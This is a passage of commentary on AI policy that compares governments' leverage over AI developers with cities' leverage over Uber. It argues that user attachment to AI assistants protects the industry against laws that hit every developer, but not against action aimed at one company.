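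Governments have more leverage over AI developers than cities had over Uber. They are large customers, and they can restrict a model on national security grounds at a few hours' notice. Anthropic says the supply chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its growing popularity with consumers may have made the loss easier to bear, but it didn't bring back the Pentagon's business.

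Competition weakens users' resistance mainly when a government acts against one company. When Fable 5 disappeared, programmers could switch to a rival. If a law had removed the most capable models from every company at once, they would have had no comparable alternative, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all have had reason to encourage their complaints. People's attachment to AI assistants in general does little for any single company, but in that case it could protect the whole industry. A testing or disclosure law could apply to every developer without provoking that reaction, because people would keep the assistants they already use.
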